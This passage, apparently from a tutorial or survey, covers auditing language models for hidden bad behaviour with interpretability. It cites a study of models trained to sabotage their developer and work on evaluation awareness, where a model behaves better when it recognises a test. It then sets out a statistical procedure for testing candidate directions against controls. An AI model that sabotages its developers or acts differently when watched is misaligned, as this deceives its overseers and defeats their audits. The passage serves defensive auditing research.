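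These models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour develops in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and others, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between activations before and after it. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for these traces even without the inputs that trigger the behaviour, but the traces may be much weaker after broader training. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) describes an easier case, in which Anthropic tested three models that it had trained to sabotage the company, mainly when its own staff used them. Anthropic did not train the models to hide the sabotage.

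Laboratories also apply interpretability to their own models. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for any audit that relies on behaviour, because a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in use.

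### A checking procedure

Before fitting any directions, an auditor should write down the target output or label, its units, the layer and tokens, and the result that would count as success. Otherwise, the auditor can keep trying directions until one passes by chance. If 50 useless directions each have a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. Units matter because changing them can reverse the order in which reduced-rank regression ranks the directions. For an open-ended search, the auditor can instead fix the set of prompts and the number of candidates to examine, then test each candidate on new prompts.

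The auditor should fit each rule on one part of the data and compare the rules on another, using the same number of directions from each. Tokens from the same text should stay in the same part, as should both members of a matched pair. Penalties and the number of components should be chosen on a third part, or the rule with more settings to tune will have an unfair advantage. The held-out data should include some inputs of a different kind, since a new sample from the same template would contain the same accidental cues. Detectors should be compared at the false-alarm rate the auditor could tolerate in practice.

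The auditor should then intervene on each surviving direction at a matched side effect, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, so that every candidate changes predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so an auditor whose trial step causes 0.004 nats of change against a limit of 0.001 should halve the step and measure again. It also helps to push both ways along each direction and at several tokens, and to compare any patch along one direction with a patch of the whole activation, to catch dormant pathways. Some larger steps are useful as a separate test for gates, as long as the auditor reports the extra side effects.

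Every intervention should also have random controls and equal-variance controls. Random directions reveal how much the model reacts to any disturbance. Equal-variance directions test whether the candidate does better than others along which activations vary just as much. To construct one, take a direction a with less variance than the candidate and a perpendicular direction b with more. The variance along

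cos(θ)a + sin(θ)b

changes continuously as θ goes from 0° to 90°, so it must equal the candidate's variance at some angle. Repeating this with different pairs gives a set of controls. For autoencoder features, the controls should fire about as often and as strongly as the candidates.

Wang and colleagues use two controls to compare a whole probe subspace with the directions that affect prediction. They measure the share of the squared loss gradient that falls within the subspace and divide it by k/d, the share expected for k random directions in d dimensions. They then take the logarithm and subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, this difference was positive in about 90% of measurements after the earliest stage of training. This suggests that the loss was more sensitive to the concepts' directions than to the control probes'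 directions, but showing that the model uses the concepts still requires an intervention.

The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the auditor ranks a candidate's effect among those of N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). The auditor therefore needs at least 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01, before any correction for testing several candidates.
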